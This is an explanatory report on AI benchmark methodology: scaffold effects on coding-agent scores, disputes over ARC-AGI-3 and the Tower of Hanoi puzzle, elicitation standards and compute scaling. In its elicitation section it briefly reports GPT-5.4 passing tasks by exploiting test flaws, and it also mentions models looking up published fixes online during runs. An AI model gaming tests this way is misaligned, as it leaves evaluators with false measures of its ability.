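| | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Change with OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21 and 20 (mean 20.5) | 27 and 27 (mean 27) | +6.5 tasks, or +14.4 points |
| HY4-Preview | 26 and 24 (mean 25) | 21 and 24 (mean 22.5) | −2.5 tasks, or −5.6 points |
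| Better model | HY4-Preview by 4.5 tasks | DeepSeek by 4.5 tasks | |

A leaderboard that used mini-SWE-agent would put HY4-Preview 10 points ahead, and one that used OpenCode would put DeepSeek 10 points ahead. Averaged over both scaffolds, the models tie exactly, at 23.75 tasks each. OpenCode averages 2 tasks more than mini-SWE-agent, but that describes neither model well. The interaction is the difference between the two changes:

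6.5 − (−2.5) = 9 tasks, or 20 points

Rerun noise explains some of this. Two runs of the same set-up typically have different results on 6 of the 45 tasks. If each difference is equally likely to favour either run, the two totals will typically differ by about √6, or 2.4 tasks. The interaction is calculated from four averages of two runs each, so rerun noise alone would typically produce an interaction of about 2.4 tasks as well. The observed interaction is 9 tasks, nearly four times as large.

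This is also one of the more extreme cases among 63 combinations (21 pairs of models and three pairs of scaffolds), so its size is partly due to selection. But even the largest of 63 chance results would usually be less than three times the size of a typical one. The ranking also reversed in both runs: one model led by 26 to 21 and then 24 to 20 in mini-SWE-agent, and the other led by 27 to 21 and then 27 to 24 in OpenCode. Model and scaffold therefore probably do interact on these tasks.

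The size of the scaffold's effect remains uncertain. HY4-Preview's results in the two scaffolds differed by five tasks in the first run, but in the second it solved 24 tasks in both. Liu and Han's 95% interval for DeepSeek's gain, which allows for a different selection of tasks, runs from 4 to 26 points. On the 445 other tasks, the gain was under 2 points. The difference between the two scaffolds varies across the seven models more than chance would usually produce (p = 0.019, before correcting for Liu and Han's tests of three pairs of scaffolds).

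### Why the studies disagree

Poor connections between a scaffold and a benchmark explain some of the largest gaps in scores. According to *Doc2Harness* (2026), changing the scaffold shifted scores on the Claw-SWE-Bench benchmark by 27.4 points, and changing the model shifted them by 29.4. But Liu and Han point out that one of the scaffolds scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter, the code that links it to the benchmark, and 73.4% with a complete one. That 54-point gain came from the adapter, so it is weak evidence about the scaffold's design. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that scaffolds can fail silently, which makes a model look weaker than it is.

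Leaked answers can also distort a comparison. Liu and Han's early runs had internet access, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models found the published repair in 71% of attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the internet. Kapoor and colleagues dropped a scaffold after finding that test data had leaked into it. Without such checks, a comparison may favor the scaffold that makes it easiest to look up the answer.

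The range of scaffolds matters at least as much. Specialist scaffolds can beat a generalist one by 30 points because they supply something the task requires, such as a suitable way to edit code. Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent all let the model read files, change them and run commands. Once a capable model can do that, more tools may add little. In one of Liu and Han's checks, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 and 37 of the hard tasks without Claude Code's editing tools, and 35 or 36 with them.

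Chance variation between single runs can explain differences of a few points, including most of those in Vats and Golev's study, but not a gap of 34 points on 50 tasks. Starace's comparison used three attempts per question and allowed for variation between questions, and Haiku's 26-point gap was still much larger than chance would be likely to produce.

Cost explains much of the remaining difference between findings. Two scaffolds can solve the same number of tasks while one costs far more, so the choice of scaffold can appear to have a large effect when cost is held fixed and almost none when only success rates are compared. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. With Claude Opus 5.5, costs per attempt in the three scaffolds were within 10% of one another. A simple scaffold isn't always the cheapest. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps per task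 in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and the growing history cancelled out the savings from mini-SWE-agent's short instructions.

### Models trained inside one scaffold

A company that makes both a model and a scaffold can use reinforcement learning to train the model inside that scaffold. The model then learns the scaffold's tool names and message format, and the habits that work there. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this may explain why Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, though they say they can't establish this from their data.

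There is good evidence that such training can affect scores. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another, while the models without this fine-tuning varied far less. The difference appeared when the scaffold changed, but its cause was in the weights.

So far, leading commercial models seem to gain only a small advantage from their developers' own scaffolds. If Anthropic's training had tied Claude Opus 5.5 closely to Claude Code, the model should have done clearly better in that scaffold. It had no lead there on the hard tasks, and its lead of about 2 points on 391 others was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 hard tasks in DeepSeek's own command-line scaffold, within the range of its results in the three general scaffolds. METR's results with Codex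 and Claude Code also suggest that the advantage is small. These models may have trained in many scaffolds, or skills learned in one scaffold may transfer well to others.

A developer could test how much a model depends on the scaffold it was trained in by training two copies of one base model, each inside a different scaffold, and then testing both copies in both scaffolds. Gundlach and colleagues argue that this dependence also affects security, because a thief who steals only the model or only the scaffold gains less if the two depend heavily on each other.

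### "Just a wrapper" and "the harness matters as much as the model"

When finished coding agents run a strong model, the surrounding software makes little difference to success rates, so calling them "just a wrapper" is close to right in that respect. An agent whose only tool is a command line performs about as well as Claude Code. But the software can change the cost by a factor of three or four. It also matters when the model needs a specialist scaffold, or when a detail such as a response limit makes a run fail.

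*How good is your harness?*, an analysis of the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, concludes that "the harness matters as much as the LLM", because picking the best harness yields a gain comparable to picking the best language model. That can be true for a particular set of harnesses and models, but the comparison depends heavily on which ones are included.

Zhang and colleagues tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 software tasks. Changing the scaffold moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved them by 2.5 to 5. But they chose models that were close together on a leaderboard, and their scaffolds ranged from a deliberately bare one that didn't retry after errors to one that checked its own work and could return to an earlier state. They acknowledge this and limit their claim to long tasks and models of similar ability. The result is useful within those limits because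 many buyers choose between similar models.

In tests with a wider range of models, the choice of model affects scores more than the choice of scaffold. Liu and Han cite the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, where scores varied by 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the model fixed, and by 16.8 points across twelve models with the scaffold fixed. On their own hard tasks, the weakest model in OpenCode solved 11 of 45 and the strongest solved 38, a difference of 60 percentage points. The largest average gap between two scaffolds for any one model was 14 points. Guo and colleagues also conclude from Terminal-Bench 2.0 that scaffolds alone can't explain the results.

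The scaffold generally matters less than the model. On difficult software repair, the best scaffolds tested here don't bring a weak model anywhere near the strongest models. But a bad scaffold can hide most of a good model's ability, and the choice of scaffold can determine which of two similarly capable models scores higher.

### What to publish with a score

Several of these teams want developers to disclose the scaffold whenever they publish an agent's score. Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" with seven headings, including the tools, how the software shortens the history, when it retries, and what it checks. For comparing models, they recommend either using one disclosed scaffold for all of them or testing every model in several. Gundlach and colleagues say the choice of scaffold should depend on the purpose of the test. They recommend using the scaffold customers will have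 to measure typical use, and trying several and keeping the best result to measure the most a model can do.

Hardy and colleagues show why a ranking of agents shouldn't be read as a ranking of models. They estimate reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the same order would appear under new test conditions. For agents, which pair a model with a scaffold, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 on all nine benchmarks. For models alone, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. Testing in more scaffolds would improve the reliability of model rankings more than adding tasks, since even an unlimited number of tasks would raise it by no more than about 0.10.

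Disclosure doesn't remove rerun noise, so Liu and Han recommend publishing a rerun beside every claimed difference. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), one such difference is equivalent to only one and a half tasks. The paper's automated search found a scaffold for Claude Opus 4.6 that scored 76.4% on 89 command-line tasks, against 74.7% for a scaffold that engineers had built by hand. Another scaffold, ForgeCode, ranked higher on the leaderboard at 81.8%, but the *Meta-Harness* team couldn't reproduce that score from the public code and suspected that it depended on unpublished components. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of ForgeCode's lead comes from its published scaffold.

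## Two disputed test results: ARC-AGI-3 and the Tower of Hanoi

A bad scaffold can hide most of a good model's ability, so a low score may mean either that the model can't do the task or that the set-up prevented it from showing that it can. In 2025 and 2026, people disputed which explanation was right for low scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games, and the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle.

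### What ARC-AGI-3 asks

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of simple games. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes tests for AI, released it in March 2026. At each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and takes one action, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine rules from the earlier ones.

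Finishing a level isn't enough for a good score. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, compares the number of actions the AI took with the number taken by a roughly average player among the people who finished the level:

level score = (person's actions / AI's actions)²

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25% on a level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. An AI that completes only the first three levels, using twice the human number of actions, therefore scores 10% on the game, so an AI can make a good deal of progress and still get a low score.

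The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. But OpenAI later estimated that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games. Another 55 "semi-private" games are for testing commercial models, and 55 more are for a competition.

### Why the official scaffold was so plain

The official test gave every model the same few sentences of instructions and no tools, because the foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence, and a scaffold can contain a lot of its designers' intelligence. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a scaffold that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, a method that would work equally well with any model.

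Every frontier model scored below 1% on the semi-private games in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 0.5%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.4%, GPT-5.4 with 0.2% and Grok 4.20 with 0.1%.

A team at Duke University gave Opus 4.6 a purpose-built scaffold that let it write Python code to search the record of its past moves. With the scaffold, its score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, TR87, but stayed at 0% on another, BP35.

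The foundation concluded from the success on TR87 that the model could read the grids well enough to play, and from the failure on BP35 that engineered scaffolds don't carry over to new games. The first conclusion is sound, at least for TR87. The second is weaker because, by the foundation's own account, the researchers had targeted three other games and had no access to the rest, so the 97.1% on TR87 seems to be a case of a scaffold that did carry over.

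### Two settings that hid ability

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in July 2026. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the figure "scandalous" for a model so good at mathematics and programming. OpenAI then looked at how the model had played and found two problems with the official scaffold, described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

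After every action, the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning, the chain of thought that OpenAI's models write but don't show to users. The model could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again at every turn. The scaffold also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold only about 42 grids. One level of the public game VC33 takes about 50 actions, so the model could lose the start of the level before it reached the end.

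OpenAI kept the private reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, which summarizes older history. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

These settings hid ability because ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player learns during a game, and the official scaffold kept erasing what the model had learned. The new settings contain no information about the games, so the extra 25 points came from what the model worked out for itself. OpenAI also trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the official scaffold put the model in an unfamiliar situation. However, OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result. It introduced the settings one after the other and reports that compaction raised the score further. But it published a figure only for the two combined, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

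The 7.8% shouldn't be compared with the 38.3%, because it comes from the semi-private games. Dividing 38.3 by 7.8 suggests a fivefold gain, but the real gain was about threefold. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. But ARC Prize's *Results* lists that 30.2% in the same column as GPT-5.6's 7.8%, so it almost certainly comes from the semi-private games too. Semi-private scores can't be reliably converted into the other kind, or the reverse. The foundation's paper describes the private games as much harder than the public ones, while ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones.

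A third scaffold produced a much higher score with the same model on the same public games.

| Scaffold for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's, with reasoning kept and history summarized | 38.3% |
| Schema, built for ARC-AGI-3 | 95.4% |

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain that Schema has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. They reran every game that scored below 80, this time with more reasoning, and kept the better result. This can only raise the score, but it is unlikely to explain most of a 57-point gap.

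According to The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet responded to OpenAI by ruling out scaffolds made for the benchmark but accepting general settings that are available to every customer. He acknowledged that comparisons could be less fair when companies use different settings, but thought this acceptable if they report the settings and the cost.

### GPT-6 Astra and the two set-ups

In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with both set-ups. In the standard scaffold, the model chose which notes to carry forward. The provider's set-up kept the model's private reasoning and summarized long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

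| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider's set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort hardly matters in the provider's set-up, although one would conclude from the standard scores alone that Astra needs a lot of reasoning to play well. With reasoning switched off, there should be little private reasoning to keep, so most of the rise from 35.2% to 96.7% probably comes from how the set-up handles the history.

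The oddest result is the model's 17.5% at low effort, which is half its score with reasoning switched off. This may be because the model does more of its reasoning in its visible notes when reasoning is switched off, and the standard scaffold keeps those notes, whereas at low effort it reasons privately and the result is lost. The foundation doesn't test this explanation, and it normally runs each set-up only once, so some of the difference may be chance.

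In the standard scaffold, the best score on the semi-private games rose from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, a gain of 55 points. The provider's set-up added another 37 points. The larger gain came without that set-up, although the headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the scaffold with the result. The provider's set-up gave Astra a better memory of its own work, but Astra still had to discover the rules of every game. With that set-up at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

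ARC Prize now publishes both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The standard scaffold shows how models compare when they all get the same minimal interface. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to win under those conditions. The provider's set-up shows how well a model plays with the memory features its developer designed for it.

This is a reasonable policy, but the same conditions can be harder for some models than for others. A scaffold that discards private reasoning handicaps a model more if it does most of its thinking there. This can even reverse a ranking. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard scaffold with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3%. With the provider's set-up, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100%, and the foundation's results page lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2. Gemini 4 Argon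 scores 49.8% in the standard scaffold and 97.5% with the provider's set-up.

The provider's set-up seems fairer for comparisons with people, since the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. But the testers couldn't write software. When the foundation ran Astra in a scaffold that let it write and run code, the model built mapping and planning programs for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

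### "The Illusion of Thinking"

A year earlier, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Apple, had started a similar argument about reasoning models. It used four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, with the help of a third peg and without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

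In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, with rules about who may be left with whom. Checker Jumping involves swapping two groups of checkers on a line, and Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks.

The models had to write out every move without tools, using at most 64,000 tokens. A single illegal move counted as failure. The reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks but began to fail at about eight. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of its attempts with eight disks and collapsed at nine. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the models collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they were well below the token limit. Giving them the solution procedure didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that reasoning models might be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

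*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests, including the output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and one for 13 takes about 82,000, so puzzles with more than 12 disks were impossible within the limit. Shojaee and colleagues later removed those cases. But the limit can't explain failures at eight disks, where the solution takes about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that the models deliberately cut long answers short, as described in some of their outputs.

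The best defense of the Apple paper is how early the errors occur. In failed attempts with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 out of 255. A model that was abbreviating a long answer would stop early, but it wouldn't put a large disk on a small one.

Errors compounding at a constant rate per move do not explain the collapse either. If a model solved the five-disk puzzle 98% of the time and every move carried the same risk of error, it would solve the eight-disk puzzle about 85% of the time. The models did far worse, so their error rate per move must have risen as the puzzle grew.

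Lawsen was right about River Crossing. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, yet every answer counted as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases and pointed out that the models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. They suspect the models had seen few examples of it in training.

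The remaining objection was to the ban on tools. Lawsen asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. In a small number of trials, the models were nearly always right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so reproducing one is weak evidence of reasoning. They compare their test to a mathematics exam that requires students to integrate by hand.

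That is a fair reason to ban tools, but the ban limits what the test can show. The results are good evidence that reasoning models of early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out a long procedure in writing, but poor evidence about what a product with a code interpreter could do. They also don't establish that later models will have the same limit. Shojaee and colleagues also doubted that a model with this weakness could write complex code. Lawsen's small experiment gives some reason to be cautious about that claim, since it included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models that had failed the written version.

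### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what someone can do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A tired speaker can garble a sentence without having forgotten any grammar. Chaz Firestone, a cognitive scientist, applied this distinction to machines in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), arguing that a difference in performance may come from unequal test conditions. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". For a language model, much of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a proper try, because the scaffold controls what the model can remember and do.

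Failing a test under a restriction counts against a model if the restriction is part of the ability being tested. Carrying out a procedure without tools is a real ability, and the models' early errors in the Tower of Hanoi are evidence that they lacked it. Those errors are much weaker evidence that a model couldn't solve the puzzle if allowed to use any method. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with its earlier thoughts deleted. This was weak evidence that it couldn't learn, because deleting a player's earlier thoughts isn't part of learning a new game.

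How easily a failure can be fixed is also evidence of its cause. If a general repair removes it, such as restoring instructions that the software cut off, the problem was in the test. A failure that persists after serious attempts at repair is more likely to be a limit of the model. Opus 4.6's 0% on BP35 with two scaffolds is therefore better evidence of a model limit than its 0% on TR87 with one, though a different scaffold might still have helped.

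Success in a generous set-up is evidence of the model's capability if the scaffold doesn't supply the solution. The scaffold that replays human moves does supply it. Astra's 99.9% score is evidence of the model's capability because the set-up was general and the games were not public.

Scores from purpose-built systems are harder to interpret. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition for a system built on a compressed open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The system had the model test ideas about each game and store confirmed rules and reusable programs in files. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than to any one component. The score is good evidence about the system, but we would need to run other models in the same scaffold to tell how much of it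 is due to Qwen.

### Which set-up suits which claim

Elicitation means trying to get a model to show the most it can do in a test. How much elicitation a test needs depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) matches three kinds of claim to different test set-ups.

| Claim | Suitable set-up |
|---|---|
| This AI can do the task | The strongest scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use |
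| This AI is better than that one | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared scaffold or a fixed set chosen in advance |
| These safeguards are strong enough | The strongest attack that the relevant kind of attacker could plausibly carry out |

By this standard, the foundation's provider set-up suits the first kind of claim and its standard scaffold suits the second. A claim that an AI can't do something is harder to support, because the AI must fail even under strong elicitation. OpenAI cites tests of hacking ability by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest limit, so that result was only a lower bound on what the model could do.

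Strong elicitation can also produce scores that are too high. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but reviewers found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting flaws in the test. Without those passes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Evaluators can also fit a scaffold too closely to the tasks they use to develop it. They can guard against this by improving the scaffold on one set of tasks and taking the final score from another. If the score drops sharply on the second set, the improvements were probably too specific to the first.

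OpenAI benefits when evaluators use set-ups that suit its models, and it asks them to include at least one run in its own scaffold, Codex. But in safety testing the advice also works against its commercial interest, because a model that is measured as better at hacking needs stronger safeguards. It is unclear from the playbook how to test whether a model is inclined to misbehave. The set-up that best reveals an ability may not be the right one for testing this, because a scaffold that lets a model work for longer may also change which kinds of misbehavior appear.

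## Studies of scale: model size, training compute and run-time compute

Raising the token limit in a test gives a model more computation without changing its weights. People call this "scaling", but they also use the word for building a larger network or training one longer. These three changes have different costs and effects, and the legal thresholds for the most powerful models are based only on training computation.

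### Three quantities called scale

Model size is the number of weights in the network, N. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations developers use to set those weights, so it depends on the amount of training text as well as on N. Run-time compute is the number of operations the finished model performs on a task.

For a network that uses all its weights on every token, a standard approximation is

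training compute = 6 × N × D

where D is the number of training tokens. Making a prediction takes about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Suppose a company trains 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is below 10²⁵, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk".

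Running the finished model takes only two operations per weight for each token, or about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. A task with a budget of 2.5 million tokens therefore takes up to about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ operations, and one with 50 million tokens takes up to about 7 × 10¹⁸. The larger budget may let the model finish work it would otherwise have to abandon, but it is only about a millionth of the 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations used in training, which is still the figure that matters under the AI Act.

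### What the scaling law predicts

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that a simple formula fitted the results:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, or average prediction penalty, and E is the part no model can remove, because text can't be predicted perfectly. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from having a limited amount of training text. The researchers estimated from their data that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

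With 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, the last two terms are each about 0.084, so the predicted loss is 1.86. Doubling both the weights and the text quadruples the training compute but lowers the loss only to 1.83. This is like guessing among 6.2 equally likely tokens instead of 6.4. The constants depend on the text and the architecture, so these numbers illustrate the formula and don't describe any particular model.

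Developers can fit such a curve to small training runs and use it to plan a large one. But the curve predicts only the average error on text similar to the training data. A drop of 0.03 in that error could come from slightly better guesses everywhere or from much better arithmetic, and the curve doesn't show which. It also leaves out post-training, tools and run-time compute.

This gap between loss and ability led to a dispute about "emergent" abilities. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, on which models scored near zero up to a certain size and then improved sharply. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. If an answer has ten tokens and all of them must be right, a steady rise in accuracy per token from 50% to 80% to 95% raises the score from 0.1% to 11% to 60%.

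The reply explains many of the sudden jumps, and later work has made average scores easier to forecast. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) concludes that benchmark accuracy follows a simple law as training compute increases. But a smooth trend in the average score across hundreds of questions isn't enough to predict when a model will first manage a particular task. As in the debate over reinforcement learning, a gradual gain in reliability can still amount to a new ability from the user's point of view.

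### Why the number of weights misleads

DeepMind used its scaling law to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, with about as much compute as it had spent on Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion. Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on, and Chinchilla, trained on about four times as much, did better on most tests.

Many newer models are also sparse, meaning they use only some of their weights for each token. In the usual design, called a mixture of experts, each block contains many small networks, and a trained router picks a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. N in the compute formula should include only the weights used for each token, so it is 37 billion, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. This is about half the compute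 of the 70-billion-weight example, although DeepSeek-V3 has nearly ten times as many weights. Using all 671 billion would give 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

Training methods also become more efficient, so a small recent model can beat a much larger old one. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimate that improvements shared across the industry made training 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024. They measured this with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Over the period they studied, the compute that the major developers needed to reach a low fixed score on it fell 50-fold. Some of the long-run gain comes from better architectures, such as the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and some from better data and post-training.

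### How well training compute predicts benchmark scores

The broadest evidence comes from the same study, in which Mertens and colleagues related the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, to the models' training compute, release period and developer. On average, ten times as much training compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to raise an expected score of 50% to about 69%.

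Training compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, and about 45% among those from major developers. Developer and release period left much of the remaining variation unexplained. Even within one company, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute as one at the 90th to perform equally well. By the same formula, 41 times the compute would raise a score of 50% to 78%.

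Compute is therefore a good guide for comparing models that differ a thousandfold in it, as many in this sample did, but a poor one for choosing between two models that differ by a factor of three.

The study's best-known figure is that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. To get this figure, the study's fitted equation divides the scores of two record-holding models, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, into parts attributed to compute, shared progress, the developer and the individual model. The figure doesn't mean that knowing the compute of two leading models lets you predict most of the difference between their scores.

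The study's result also depends heavily on a guess about GPT-4.5's training compute, because OpenAI hasn't published the model's size or the amount of training text. Mertens and colleagues report that the top model's compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, so GPT-4.5 would have needed about 4 × 10²⁷. That is more than four times the highest estimate for any model in the database of Epoch AI, a research organization. If the figure for GPT-4.5 is too high, the equation overstates compute's contribution and makes GPT-4.5 look inefficient. The study did find it inefficient for an OpenAI model.

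Estimates of compute can also make the relationship between compute and benchmark scores look stronger than it is. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which uses Epoch AI's database, explains that Epoch AI prefers to count operations or work from the hardware, but sometimes infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores. Using those entries to test whether compute predicts scores would be circular. The estimates are also imprecise, as Epoch AI expects its "confident" ones to be within a factor of 3 of the true value and its "speculative" ones within a factor of 31.

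The more optimistic result in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* is compatible with all this. A developer can forecast scores well if it keeps the same recipe and knows the exact compute, but an outsider can't do this with only rough compute estimates for companies that use different recipes.

### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each full generation of GPT, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke this pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, yet did better on many useful tasks, including programming and search.

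Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reinforcement learning methods for reasoning then let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the new post-training matches the performance of $200 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the old post-training. The factor of ten is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

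OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. But experiments on a larger model take longer and cost more, good post-training data were scarce, and Anthropic's models were ahead at programming. OpenAI was also short of chips. The old trend implied a pretraining run of 10²⁷ operations for GPT-5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You that a run of that size would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months.

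All of this concerns only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI spent much more on experiments. It is also unclear what should count as training compute. For example, a large model wrote the training data for DeepSeek's small distilled models, and the large model's own training could be included in their totals or left out.

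Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, because developers couldn't keep multiplying post-training compute for long before it became a large share of the total. The prediction seems to have been right, since Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra has the highest compute estimate in Epoch AI's database, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", so the company seems to have scaled up both pre-training and post-training.

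Astra had the highest estimated compute but did not come first on every test. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it scored 166 on Epoch AI's overall index, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but was behind Fable 5.1 on software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put it level with GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 points below Fable 5.1 on a different general index. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether Fable 5.1 achieved these results with less compute than Astra. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models.

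### Capability as a curve over the token budget

Benchmark scores usually come from a single token budget. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how performance changed with the budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* recommends describing a model's capability as a curve of score against token budget. If the score is still rising as the budget grows, it is only a lower bound on the model's capability.

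For its cybersecurity tasks, AISI estimates time horizons for an 80% chance of success, instead of the 50% that METR used. The best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the upward trend in time horizons was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI had earlier estimated, at the smaller budget, that time horizons doubled every 4.7 months. With a trend 60% steeper, they would double about every 2.9 months, though the earlier estimate covers a somewhat different period.

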